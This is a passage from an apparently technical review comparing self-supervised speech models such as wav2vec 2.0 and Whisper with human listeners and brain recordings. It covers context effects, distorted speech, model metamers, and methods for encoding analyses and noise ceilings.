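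Pouw and colleagues also traced how the model uses the next sound. The model transcribed "thi[m] packet" as "thin packet" but "thi[m] leaflet" as "thim leaflet". The researchers ran the "leaflet" recording again and, in one of the first five transformer layers, replaced the network's activity during the l with its activity during the p in "packet". The transcription changed from "thim" to "thin". Replacing the activity for the whole word "leaflet" had no stronger effect, so the single neighbouring phone was enough. This experiment is better evidence about mechanism than a probe because it changes the model's output.

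All these transcriptions come from a model that has learned spelling. When Pouw and colleagues applied their probes to the pre-trained version, the results were similar except in the last layers, where the difference between restored and unrestored consonants grew in the fine-tuned model and shrank in the pre-trained one. The pre-trained model produces no transcriptions to check, so the probes give only indirect evidence that it compensates.

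### Repeating patterns

The context effects above involve one or two neighbouring sounds. Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025, *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*) asked whether a model can also pick up a pattern it has never encountered, as eight-month-old infants do. After hearing a continuous stream of syllables for about two minutes, infants can distinguish the three-syllable "words" that recur in it from other combinations.

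Orhan and colleagues trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 on speech, music, environmental sounds or a mixture, then kept the weights fixed. They masked one sound at a time and measured the contrastive loss, which measures how poorly the network predicts the masked sound. If the loss falls as a pattern repeats, the network is using the earlier repetitions. For the mixture-trained model, the loss fell on the second and third syllables of each "word" but stayed high on the first, which was unpredictable because the words came in random order.

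The same model detected repeating sequences of 5 and 20 tones and took longer to detect more complicated patterns, as people do. Orhan and colleagues then repeated the patterns with new tones each time, so that copying earlier sounds would not help. The model still detected most of them but failed on the two most complex.

The models trained only on speech failed every test, even when the test material was made of syllables. Models trained on music acquired the ability fastest. Orhan and colleagues think this is because music repeats whole sequences, while people rarely say the same sentence several times in a row. Models can therefore acquire the ability without labels, but it depends on the kind of sound they are trained on. The widely used wav2vec 2.0 models were trained on speech from audiobooks.

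The network also had to be changed before it resembled people. The standard wav2vec 2.0 had access to later repetitions, so it detected a repeating sequence from its first tone, which no listener could do. Once Orhan and colleagues prevented it from using future sound, detection began during the second repetition, as in people. Unlike people, the model still has a perfect record of up to 20 seconds of sound and no long-term memory of earlier recordings.

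### Which effects have needed labels

Networks trained without labels show a bias against sound sequences that English forbids, and they detect repeating patterns. Compensation for tone has so far been only partial, and has appeared only with fine-tuning or a trained probe. The clear evidence of compensation for place assimilation comes from a fine-tuned recogniser. Kirby and colleagues conclude that, at least for tones, predicting sound from its context is unlikely to produce human-like compensation by itself, and that a model needs some further way to form stable categories.

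People may adjust for neighbouring sounds in another way. Listeners are more likely to report "ga" than "da" after "al" than after "ar". One explanation is that they allow for the way an l pulls the tongue forward in the next consonant. Kingston (2014) argues instead for auditory contrast, in which a sound seems lower in frequency after a higher one and higher after a lower one. Part of his evidence is that non-speech sounds also shift how people hear a following consonant. Auditory contrast would require no phoneme categories. Fowler, Best and McRoberts (1990), in *Young infants' perception of liquid coarticulatory influences on following stop consonants*, studied the effect in infants, who have had no labelled training. Kirby and colleagues cite a similar experiment with Japanese quail, which were first trained to respond differently to clear examples of "da" and "ga" but were not taught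 how a preceding sound should change their responses. These experiments used consonants, and tones may work differently, but the results suggest that wav2vec 2.0 may lack some basic auditory process that fine-tuning on transcripts only partly replaces.

The choice of model may matter too. The experiments on /l/ and /r/, tones, assimilation and repeating patterns all used wav2vec 2.0. When Choi and colleagues measured how far information about a phone spreads into the neighbouring frames, WavLM gave the clearest results and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both datasets. Testing WavLM on the Mandarin continua would help show whether the missing compensation is common to self-supervised models or specific to wav2vec 2.0.

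## Do models and listeners fail on the same distorted speech?

The recogniser that turned "clea[m] pan" into "clean pan" was working from clear recordings. On clear speech, two systems can both be right for different reasons, because speech carries the same information in more than one way. English speakers mark the d of "bad" by vibrating their vocal folds and also by making the vowel longer than in "bat". A system that relies only on vowel length and one that relies only on vibration will both transcribe "bad" correctly. If an experimenter shortens the vowel, only the first system will write "bat". Altered speech therefore shows which cues a system depends on, and researchers can check whether people make the same mistakes.

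Accuracy on clear speech is also a poor predictor of accuracy in noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Google's Gemini, which takes in audio directly, with a system that transcribes speech with Whisper and passes the text to a language model. Both judged whether a spoken sentence was positive or negative. On clean recordings, Gemini got 90.4% right, 2 points more than the Whisper system. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy fell to 80.2%, 5.6 points below the Whisper system's.

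Most tests of this kind require responses in words, so researchers have to use fine-tuned models. If such a model fails where people fail, either the pre-training or the fine-tuning could be the cause.

### Clipped, reversed and interrupted speech

Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, gave three speech recognisers a set of standard listening tests and compared the results with people's. The tests altered speech by flattening the loudest parts of the sound wave, removing the quietest parts, blurring changes over time or across frequencies, removing the regular vibration of the voice, or adding competing talkers. The results of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser were relatively close to those of listeners, and the newer and more accurate systems tended to match people better.

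All three systems nevertheless differed from people in how they handled changes to the spectrum, and in how they used periodicity (the regular vibration of the voice) and temporal fine structure (the pattern of individual pressure oscillations in a sound). Saddler and McDermott (2024) note that fibres in the mammalian auditory nerve fire in step with these oscillations up to a limit of 3,000 to 5,000 per second. A network that takes in the raw waveform, as wav2vec 2.0 does, also receives this detail, but its training does not require it to use the detail as an ear would.

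Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested four speech recognisers across many degrees of distortion. All four got about 80% of words right on unaltered audiobook recordings. Three were trained with supervision throughout, and the fourth was a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0. The researchers cut each recording into short windows, altered the sound inside every window, and plotted errors against the length of the window or the strength of the change. They then compared the shapes of these curves with published curves for human listeners.

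| Change to the speech | Listeners | The four recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sound samples within each window | Recognition drops quickly as windows get longer | Same shape, with speech unrecognisable at about 2 ms |
| Play each window backwards | Near-perfect from 5 to 50 ms, partly intelligible beyond 100 ms | Close to the human curve |
| Speed up or slow down | Cope up to a factor of 3 to 4, with speeding up more harmful | Same lopsided curve |
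| Replace half the speech with noise or silence | Nearly full recovery at some window lengths, poor at others | Differ from one another, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
| Speed up, then insert silences | Recover much of what speeding up cost | No recovery |

The agreement in the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because shuffling samples over 2 milliseconds destroys the local spectrum, and any system that needs the spectrum will fail at about that point. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that such curves may show where speech carries its information but little about how a system processes it.

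Interruptions separate the systems better, because they leave enough speech for a good strategy to help. In the masking test, the noise had about eight times the power of the speech and covered half of it. As the interruptions got shorter, some of the recognisers went from moderate accuracy to very poor accuracy at around 100 milliseconds, then did best at 50 milliseconds and below. People recover at intermediate lengths, get worse again at moderately short ones, and improve slightly at the shortest. The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser came closest to this pattern, though its error rates still differed from people's. Its pre-training involved filling in hidden stretches of sound, which may have helped, but it also differed from the other three recognisers in architecture and input, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of self-supervision.

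Adolfi and colleagues deliberately judged the curves by eye, because a single agreement score can hide a curve of the wrong shape. Their comparison therefore doesn't quantify how close each model is to people, and its human curves come from older experiments with other recordings.

### Speech that silence makes easier

The last row of the table, repackaged speech, shows the clearest failure. To make it, an experimenter compresses each 250-millisecond piece of a sentence to a third of its length, about 83 milliseconds, without changing the pitch, and then adds silence after each piece. Listeners struggle with the compressed sentence alone. Silences of 167 milliseconds restore its original duration, and people understand much more of it, although silence adds no information about the words. Longer silences make the sentence harder to understand again.

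None of the four recognisers improved at any setting. Speeding up the speech made them worse, and inserting silence made them worse still, even when the silence exactly made up for the lost time.

The silences may help people because the brain takes in speech in time with its own slow rhythms, and the silences give those rhythms time to keep up. Or they may restore the spacing of the rises in loudness that listeners use as landmarks. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the recognisers lack any such mechanism and that more capacity or different training would not supply one, but they did not test this by training a recogniser on distorted speech. All four designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the result may not carry over to current systems. Still, the recognisers' failure can't be due only to lack of practice, since people benefit from the silences without special training.

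### Missing sounds

When a cough or a burst of noise replaces one sound in a word, people often hear the word as complete, but if silence replaces the sound, they notice the gap. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, tested for this phonemic restoration effect in Whisper, which is supervised, and in a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0. They used 30 long words, such as "abdominal", and 30 invented words with matching endings, such as "gobflominal". In each, they covered one consonant with noise or replaced it with noise or silence. They trained probes on each network's layers to identify the consonant's place and manner of articulation and its voicing.

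Probes on wav2vec 2.0 were more accurate for real words than for invented ones, and people also restore missing sounds more readily in real words. Traces of the missing consonant in the neighbouring sounds helped both networks. But replacing the consonant with noise disrupted the encoding more than replacing it with silence, whereas people hear the missing consonant when noise replaces it but not when silence does.

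This mismatch is less decisive than it seems, because a probe measures something closer to inferring the missing sound than to hearing it. A listener who notices the gap in "abdomi_al" can still work out that the missing sound is an n. Samuel's experiments separate inferring a sound from hearing it by testing whether listeners can tell a speech sound with noise added from noise that has replaced the sound. A closer test of the networks would check whether their representations of these two stimuli are similar.

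### Listening in noise

Newer recognisers have closed much of the gap with human listeners in ordinary noise. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a university press release, describes how Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff compared wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper with native British listeners. The speakers were recorded with and without a cotton face mask, and the background was either static or pub noise. People generally outperformed both systems, but the latest version of Whisper did better than people, with one exception. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* reports that recognisers built from millions of hours of unsupervised training data perform like listeners with anything from normal hearing to mild impairment.

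Audiologists measure how well people understand speech in noise with the speech reception threshold, the speech-to-noise ratio in decibels at which a person gets half the words right. A lower threshold means better hearing. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) measured Whisper's threshold with sentences that audiologists use for diagnosis. On unpredictable American English sentences, where guessing from context helps little, the largest version of Whisper scored like a mildly hearing-impaired person. Its threshold was 4.9 decibels worse in German, so it needed the speech to be about three times as powerful relative to the noise. In rooms with echoes, its threshold was at least 5.9 decibels worse than listeners', a factor of nearly four in power.

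These thresholds show how much noise a recogniser tolerates, but not which words it gets wrong. The human score also depends on the procedure. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of software that cleans up noisy recordings, 20 listeners could pause and replay clips that averaged 11 seconds, so they had to rely much less on memory. Listeners who hear each sentence only once will do worse against the same recogniser.

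Some noise disrupts speech models but barely affects people. Gessinger and colleagues cite work by Olivier and Raj, who calculated noise to mislead Whisper. The noise was thousands of times weaker than the speech, so people could hardly hear it, but it substantially increased Whisper's errors. In another study they cite, ordinary environmental noise affected wav2vec 2.0 severely and the large Whisper much less, while the large wav2vec 2.0 best withstood noise designed to mislead it, so robustness to one kind of noise evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to another. The comparison with people is also somewhat unequal, because nobody can inspect a listener's brain closely enough to design such noise for it.

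### Predicting what people mishear

The purely self-supervised model can still be tested on errors without transcribing anything. Cuervo and Marxer (2023), in *On the benefits of self-supervised learned speech representations*, used its representations to predict where people make mistakes on 3,207 English words in noise. Fifteen listeners heard each word, and at least six of them misheard it in the same way, for example "bit" as "bet". Such shared errors come more from the sound than from one person's lapse of attention.

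Cuervo and Marxer ran the noisy recordings through a large wav2vec 2.0 and trained a small second network on 80% of the words to mark which stretches people had misheard. In "bit", it should mark only the vowel. They did the same with two fine-tuned versions of the model and with a ratemap, a spectrogram modelled on the ear. The table gives F1 scores on words left out of training. F1 is high only if the network marks most of the misheard stretches and few others, and 1 is perfect.

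| Input to the second network | Noisy and clean recording | Noisy recording only |
|---|---|---|
| Ratemap | 0.710 | 0.672 |
| wav2vec 2.0, self-supervised only | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| Fine-tuned on audiobook transcripts | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| Fine-tuned again on the noisy words | 0.766 | 0.689 |

Fine-tuning made the predictions worse. Cuervo and Marxer suggest that a recogniser learns to identify the right phone despite the noise, and in doing so loses information about which stretches are confusing. They could not separate the effect of more fine-tuning from that of noisy training data, because their attempt to fine-tune the original model on the noisy words alone failed.

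The fifth of 24 transformer layers worked best when the clean recording was available, and the seventh when it was not. The model's training objective also carried some information. When Cuervo and Marxer hid each frame and its four nearest neighbors and gave the second network only the resulting contrastive loss, it scored 0.674, about the same as the ratemap.

This is the best evidence in favour of the self-supervised model on distorted speech, and it fits the ABX results, where the models' distances reflected which individual recordings people found hard. But the second network learned from human errors, so the match doesn't come from the representations alone, and a ratemap with the same training achieves most of the same performance. The task also tests only where an error occurs, not what the listener hears instead, such as whether "bit" becomes "bet" or "bat". Predicting those substitutions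 would show a resemblance to human hearing most clearly.

### Sounds that only the model recognises

The distortions so far test cues that researchers already suspected were important. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead started from what a network ignores. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a perceiver can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is a sound that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a different sound does. Feather and colleagues made model metamers as follows.

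1. Play a natural recording of a word to the network and store the activity in one layer.
2. Start from white noise and measure how far the activity it produces in that layer is from the stored activity.
3. Adjust the noise slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat many times.
4. Check that the match is far closer than between two unrelated recordings, and that the network still reports the original word.
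5. Play the result to people and ask them which word they hear.

If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the word in the metamer, even if it sounds odd. A metamer that matches the original sound at one layer also matches it at every later layer, because later layers receive no other input. If people cannot recognise the word, then by that layer the network has already discarded information they need.

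Feather and colleagues tested two supervised auditory networks trained to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. The first stage of each network was a fixed simulation of the inner ear. Twenty listeners chose from 793 words. They could recognise metamers from early layers, but recognition fell sharply for late layers, whose metamers sounded like noise. The networks still identified the words in these late-layer metamers.

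Other networks mostly failed to recognise these late-layer sounds too, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Adversarial training repeatedly looks for the small change to an input that pushes the network most towards a wrong answer, and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Metamers from networks trained this way were easier for people to recognise, especially when the changes were made to the output of the simulated ear, but many late-layer metamers were still unintelligible.

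A network can do badly on this test and well on others. Across 17 auditory networks, the recognisability of a network's metamers was almost uncorrelated (−0.06) with how well the network predicted fMRI responses in the auditory cortex. Passing the test is also uninformative on its own, as Feather and colleagues point out, because a network that copied its input would pass perfectly.

The self-supervised networks in the study were all vision models, and their late-layer metamers were about as unrecognisable as those of supervised ones. Nobody seems to have made metamers from wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, and the result is hard to predict. These models keep a good deal of detail that a word recogniser can discard, including who is speaking, so their metamers might be easier to understand even if the models are no closer to human hearing.

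## How is a speech model compared with brain recordings?

Researchers can compare a purely self-supervised speech model with brain recordings without transcribing the audio. They play the audio to a person, run the same audio through the model, and use the model's output to predict the person's brain activity. This encoding analysis takes several steps, and some of the choices researchers make in those steps change a model's score by more than the usual difference between two models.

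### From an audiobook to a brain score

Millet and colleagues studied wav2vec 2.0 using two public collections of fMRI recordings. In the first, Narratives, English speakers listened to stories. In the second, speakers of English, French and Mandarin listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. People heard about an hour of speech and had no task except to listen. The researchers ran the same audio through the network in 10-second windows, starting a new window every 5 seconds, and kept the output of all 19 layers (seven convolutional and twelve transformer). They analysed each layer, person and voxel separately.

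The fMRI signal is much slower than the network's output and lags behind the sound, so the two then have to be aligned in time. Millet and colleagues did this with a haemodynamic response function, a standard curve for the rise and fall of blood oxygen after a brief burst of brain activity. They treated each of the layer's 768 numbers as if it were brain activity. They replaced its value at every moment with a copy of the curve scaled to that value, added up the overlapping copies, and took the total at the time of each image. This gives 768 slow, smooth signals, each with one value per image.

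This method assumes the same response curve in every voxel. Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, estimated the curve from the data instead. They gave the regression four copies of the features, each shifted by a different delay and given its own weights, which quadrupled the number of weights. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, tested how many delays are useful. In two of their three story-listening collections, scores rose until the delays covered about 9 to 12 seconds, and longer delays added little or made the predictions worse.

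Electrocorticography (ECoG) records activity through electrodes on the brain surface, which avoids the slow blood response. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, used ECoG recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to 30 minutes of a podcast. They measured high-gamma activity, the strength of the signal between 70 and 200 Hz, at each of 1,268 electrodes. They related it to acoustic features from the preceding half second, and to a speech model's last vector for a longer window of audio ending at the same moment. They sampled everything only four times a second, roughly the rate of spoken words, and so lost much of ECoG's time resolution.

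The next step is a regression for every voxel or electrode. Let $x_t$ be the layer's 768 time-matched numbers for image $t$, and let $y_t$ be the voxel's recorded value. Ridge regression finds the 768 weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - w^\top x_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error over all images. The second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a penalty, $\lambda$. The English recording of *The Little Prince* lasts 94 minutes, or 2,820 images, so a fit on four fifths of it has only about three images per weight. With so few images, the regression can fit noise, which makes its predictions for new audio worse. The second term limits this by growing with the weights, so a feature gets a large weight only if that reduces the error a lot.

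With a single feature and a penalty $\lambda$, the best weight is $\sum x_t y_t / (\sum x_t^2 + \lambda)$. If the two sums are 50 and 100, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty, 0.25 with a penalty of 100, and practically zero with a penalty of $10^8$. Millet and colleagues tried 20 penalties between 10 and $10^8$. For each voxel, they kept the penalty that gave the best predictions on a held-out part of the training data.

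To score the fit, they split each person's data into five parts, fitted the weights on four and predicted the voxel's activity during the fifth. They then computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activity. They repeated this until each part had been the test once, and the brain score is the average of the five correlations. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, interpret successful prediction of held-out data as evidence that some of the information in the features is also present in that voxel's activity.

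Other researchers report $R^2$, the share of the variance that the predictions explain, which depends on the predictions' size as well as their shape. If a prediction has exactly the right shape but is twice as large as the recorded signal, the correlation is 1 but $R^2$ is 0, because the error is as large as the signal.

The table compares the settings of three studies.

| | Millet and colleagues | Vaidya and colleagues | Shimizu and colleagues |
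|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | fMRI, 412 people | fMRI, 6 people | ECoG, 9 patients |
| Audio per person | About an hour | More than 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Audio window for the network | 10 s | 64 s | Seven lengths from 0.5 to 30 s |
| Timing | Fixed response curve | Four delays, each with its own weights | Window ending at the moment of the recording |
| Test data | Each fifth in turn | A separate 10-minute story | Each fifth in turn, as one unbroken block |

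### How high a score could be

Brain recordings are noisy, and no model can predict the noise. Suppose that a voxel's activity during a story has a variance of 100. Of this, 16 comes from the story and would recur if the person heard it again, and the other 84 comes from the scanner, head movements and unrelated brain activity. A model that predicted the recurring part perfectly would correlate with the recording at $\sqrt{16/100}$, or 0.40. This upper limit is the noise ceiling. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance that recurs, $\sigma_\eta^2$ the noise variance, and $n$ the number of listenings that researchers average, then

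$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

Averaging the responses to ten listenings cuts the noise variance from 84 to 8.4 and raises the ceiling to 0.81. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) used a test story with ten repeats and divided each voxel's score by that voxel's ceiling.

A model with a correlation of 0.20 in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.40 reaches half the ceiling in correlation. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 0.04 of the variance out of an explainable 0.16, or a quarter. Researchers sometimes confuse the two measures. *TRIBE* (2025), which predicts fMRI responses to films, reports an average normalised correlation of 0.54 and describes it as 54% of the explainable variance, but the correct figure is about 30%.

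A second mistake, treating the correlation between two listenings as the highest correlation a model can reach, makes models look better still. In the example, the correlation between two listenings would be 0.16, because only 16% of the variance is common to both. A model could therefore explain at most 16% of the variance in one listening, and its highest possible correlation is the square root of that share, 0.40. A model that scores 0.12 has reached 30% of the possible correlation, but someone who took 0.16 as the ceiling would credit it with 75%. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* suggests, from a systematic review of the literature, that this mistaken reading is the most common one.

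The recurring part of the signal is unknown, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from repeated recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for how four of the five usual methods behave, analyses the fifth (leave-one-out prediction) less fully, and checks all five on simulated and real data. The first two methods in the table estimate the ceiling for an average of several recordings, and the other three estimate it for a single recording.

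| Method | What researchers compute | With repeats by one person under the same conditions | With recordings from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split half | Correlation between the averages of two halves, corrected for the smaller number of recordings | Accurate if the noise is equal across repeats | Too low, but less so with more people |
| Variance across repeats | Variance of the average, minus the noise estimated from differences between repeats | Accurate | Too low, but less so with more people |
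| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlation of one recording with the average of the others | Slightly too low | Too low, however many people |
| Correlation with the full average | The same, but with the recording itself in the average | Usually slightly too high | Too low with many people |
| Leave-one-out prediction | A regression that predicts one person's recording from the others', extrapolated to more people | Seldom used | Too low in practice |

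Estimating the ceiling from different people's recordings can make it too low, because people's responses can be reliable without being alike. Suppose a voxel follows the speaker's pitch in one listener and loudness in another. An encoding model fitted separately to each listener can predict both responses, but the two recordings hardly correlate, so the estimated ceiling is low. The model may then score above 100% of that ceiling. Adding recordings from more people does not fix this for the two correlation methods.

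Millet and colleagues estimated their ceiling in this way, using a ridge regression to predict the activity of each of 290 Narratives listeners from the average activity of the others. In Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex, the ceiling was 0.287 and wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.214, or 74% of the ceiling. If the true ceiling is higher, the true percentage is lower. In such cases, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalised one, which here would be 21% to 74%. The lower end assumes noiseless recordings, so the true percentage is almost certainly well above 21%. Maier and colleagues tested the methods on responses to images and to a television episode, but not to speech alone.

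### What the model adds to simpler features

A high score does not reveal which information in a layer produced it. If the layer contains the sound spectrum and a voxel responds to the spectrum, the layer will predict that voxel even if it contains nothing else of use. Variance partitioning tests this with three regressions: one on the simple features, one on the layer, and one on both together. If $R^2_A$, $R^2_M$ and $R^2_{A,M}$ are the shares of variance that the acoustic features, the model and the combination explain on held-out data, then

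$$\text{unique to the model} = R^2_{A,M} - R^2_A \qquad\qquad \text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_M - R^2_{A,M}$$

Suppose that the acoustic features explain 0.040 of the variance, the model 0.050 and both together 0.055. The model then explains 0.055 − 0.040 = 0.015 that the acoustic features do not, and the acoustic features explain 0.055 − 0.050 = 0.005 that the model does not. The two share 0.040 + 0.050 − 0.055 = 0.035. The model predicts better than the acoustic features, but they also explain 70% of the variance that it explains.

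The arithmetic works only if the combined regression fits well, and it can overfit because it has more weights than the other two. If it reached only 0.048, the model would seem to add 0.008, the shared part would grow to 0.042, and the part unique to the acoustic features would be −0.002, which is impossible. Researchers reduce the problem with banded ridge regression, which uses a separate penalty for each set of features. With a single penalty, the regression can underuse a small set, such as a few dozen frequency bands, when it is combined with hundreds of numbers from a network. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, also kept the best-scoring subset of features in each voxel, so adding features could not lower the score.

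Vaidya and colleagues report the square root of each part, which puts it on the same scale as a correlation. In the example, the model's unique 0.015 becomes 0.12 and the combined 0.055 becomes 0.23, so the unique part looks like half the total when it is about a quarter. Researchers also have to square a noise ceiling expressed as a correlation before dividing a share of variance by it, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) does. With a ceiling of 0.40, the unique 0.015 is about 9% of the explainable 0.16.

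### Comparing distances instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no regression from the layer to the voxels. Researchers play a set of separate sounds and measure how different the brain's responses are for every pair. They do the same with the layer's representations, and then correlate the two lists of distances. Four syllables make six pairs (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Distance in the layer | Distance in the brain area |
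|---|---|---|
| "sa" and "za" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "ba" and "pa" | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "pa" and "sa" | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "ba" and "za" | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "pa" and "za" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "ba" and "sa" | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The same two pairs are closest in the layer and the brain area, but the other four are ordered differently, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.71. RSA also has a noise ceiling. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes how researchers estimate its upper and lower bounds by comparing each person's distances with the group average, once with that person included and once without.

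RSA resembles the ABX test more than an encoding analysis does, because it uses a layer's distances as they are. If the speaker's voice dominates those distances and a brain area responds only to the phone, RSA gives a poor match, even though a regression could predict the area well. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that RSA also needs less data because it has no weights to fit, whereas regression can show which voxels a model accounts for.

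The two methods can therefore rank models differently, and neither is always right. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated responses from a known set of features, replaced some of the features to make a rival set, and counted how often each method identified the true one. Regression did better than a common form of RSA when the response was a weighted sum of the features. This form of RSA did better when the response depended on the distances between stimuli through an S-shaped curve, but its advantage disappeared with a different distance measure. Fitting weights to the features improved the match for both the true set and the rival, so it did not consistently help tell them apart.

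### What each control rules out

A brain score means little without a comparison, and each comparison excludes a different explanation.

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The architecture alone produces the match |
| The same network trained on non-speech sounds | Learning from any kind of sound is enough |
| The same network trained on a foreign language | Learning from any speech is enough |
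| Spectrogram or other acoustic features | The layer only passes on the sound spectrum |
| Word rate or phoneme rate | The layer only tracks when and how fast someone speaks |
| Test audio from a separate story | The regression exploits the similarity of neighbouring images |

A network with random weights scores above zero because its output still changes whenever the sound does. Only a trained network's gain over this score can come from training. Training also changes how much of the surrounding audio a network uses. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) found that this span grows through the layers of a trained HuBERT but stays narrow in an untrained one. Part of the gain could therefore come from the longer span rather than from what the network has learned about speech.

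Feghhi and colleagues found that simple features of a text can explain some scores of untrained networks. Untrained versions of the text model GPT2-XL predicted fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, but adding them to a model based on each sentence's length and position in the passage did not improve its predictions.

The model trained on non-speech sounds is a stricter control than the untrained one because, like the speech model, it has learned from 600 hours of audio. The foreign-language control separates the effect of speech in general from that of the listener's own language. Millet and colleagues trained all of these versions with the same settings, so the comparisons isolate the effect of the training audio. Ready-made models are harder to compare this way because they usually also differ in size and amount of training data.

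Acoustic baselines and word rate are rival predictors, not versions of the network. *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* includes a word-rate feature, which is 1 whenever a word is spoken. If a brain area responds more strongly when words come faster, this feature will predict its response, and so will any network layer from which words can be counted. A speech model could beat each baseline separately just by combining the information in them, so a stronger test puts all the baselines into one regression and checks whether adding the model still improves the prediction.

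The last control concerns how the data are split into training and test sets. Blood flow changes slowly, so consecutive fMRI images are very similar. If researchers assign images to the two sets at random, most test images have close neighbours in the training set. The regression can then predict a test image from the images around it using any features that also change slowly, even if they don't describe the speech.

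Feghhi and colleagues built features that encoded only which sentences belonged to the same passage and how close together they were. With shuffled splits, these features predicted brain responses better than GPT2-XL did. Binhuraib and colleagues also found much higher scores with shuffled splits in Narratives and *The Little Prince*, the two collections that Millet and colleagues used. Splitting the data into unbroken blocks of time lowered the scores, and discarding the images next to the boundaries between blocks lowered them further.

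Unbroken training and test blocks from one story still share a narrator and a topic. Vaidya and colleagues avoided this overlap by testing on a separate story, but it lasts only ten minutes, or 300 brain images, so the score depends on how typical that story is.

### How choices move the score

The data split can change the ranking of models or layers as well as the size of the scores. Feghhi and colleagues found that the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with unbroken blocks. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so a study that shuffled its data would have tended to pick the wrong layers.

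The choice of layer also affects comparisons between models. When Binhuraib and colleagues compared text and speech models, they used the best-scoring layer for the text models but the final encoder layer for Whisper and HuBERT. Vaidya and colleagues had found that HuBERT scored highest at the ninth of its twelve layers, so this choice probably put the speech models at a disadvantage. Using the best layer for every model is fairer, as long as researchers select it on separate data from the data used for the final score.

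The best context length, or how much audio the network receives at once, differs between models, so using a single length for all of them would favour some over others. Shimizu and colleagues tried seven lengths and found the highest correlations at 30 seconds for HuBERT and Whisper and at 5 seconds for WavLM. They picked these lengths by their scores on the test data, which slightly inflates the scores of all three models. *Mind the Gap* (2025), an fMRI study, reports the best result for Whisper at 16 seconds. Context also determines whether a network can use later sound. Vaidya and colleagues took the vector at the end of each 64-second window, which can reflect only past sound, whereas most vectors in the 10-second windows of Millet and colleagues can also reflect sound that the listener has not yet heard.

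Scores often differ most because of the choice of voxels or electrodes. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, the best layer of Whisper scored 0.073 when averaged over all 1,268 electrodes, most of which were outside the areas that respond to speech, while the best single electrodes reached about 0.7. Millet and colleagues reported an average of 0.025 over all voxels, compared with 0.214 in Heschl's gyrus. Binhuraib and colleagues also found lower scores for participants who moved their heads more, in all three of their collections.

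Laboratories also combine these settings differently. Binhuraib and colleagues list four well-known studies of language models that used zero, four, six and eight delays respectively. Readers therefore cannot tell which model is closer to the brain by comparing a score of 0.08 in one paper with 0.05 in another, unless both scores come from the same recordings and analysis.

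## How well do the models predict brain responses to speech, and do their layers follow the order of brain areas?

Self-supervised speech models usually predict activity in the brain's speech areas better than spectrograms or phonetic labels do on the same recordings. However, a network not trained on speech also achieves much of their score.

A few brain areas come up repeatedly in these studies. Signals from the ear pass through the auditory nerve and midbrain to the cortex, where most arrive first in the primary auditory cortex, in Heschl's gyrus. The superior temporal gyrus, next to it on the side of the brain, and the groove below, the superior temporal sulcus, both respond strongly to speech. The inferior frontal gyrus, farther forward, includes Broca's area and contributes to language more generally.

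### Better than hand-designed features, except in Heschl's gyrus

Vaidya and colleagues used fMRI recordings of six people who listened to 27 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. They tested wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and two older self-supervised models, all trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, against five alternatives:

- the energy in each frequency band of the sound
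- spectrotemporal modulations, which describe how fast the energy changes over time and across frequencies and are a standard model of the primary auditory cortex
- 14 articulatory features that describe how a speaker produces each phoneme
- a list of 985 numbers for each word that reflects its meaning
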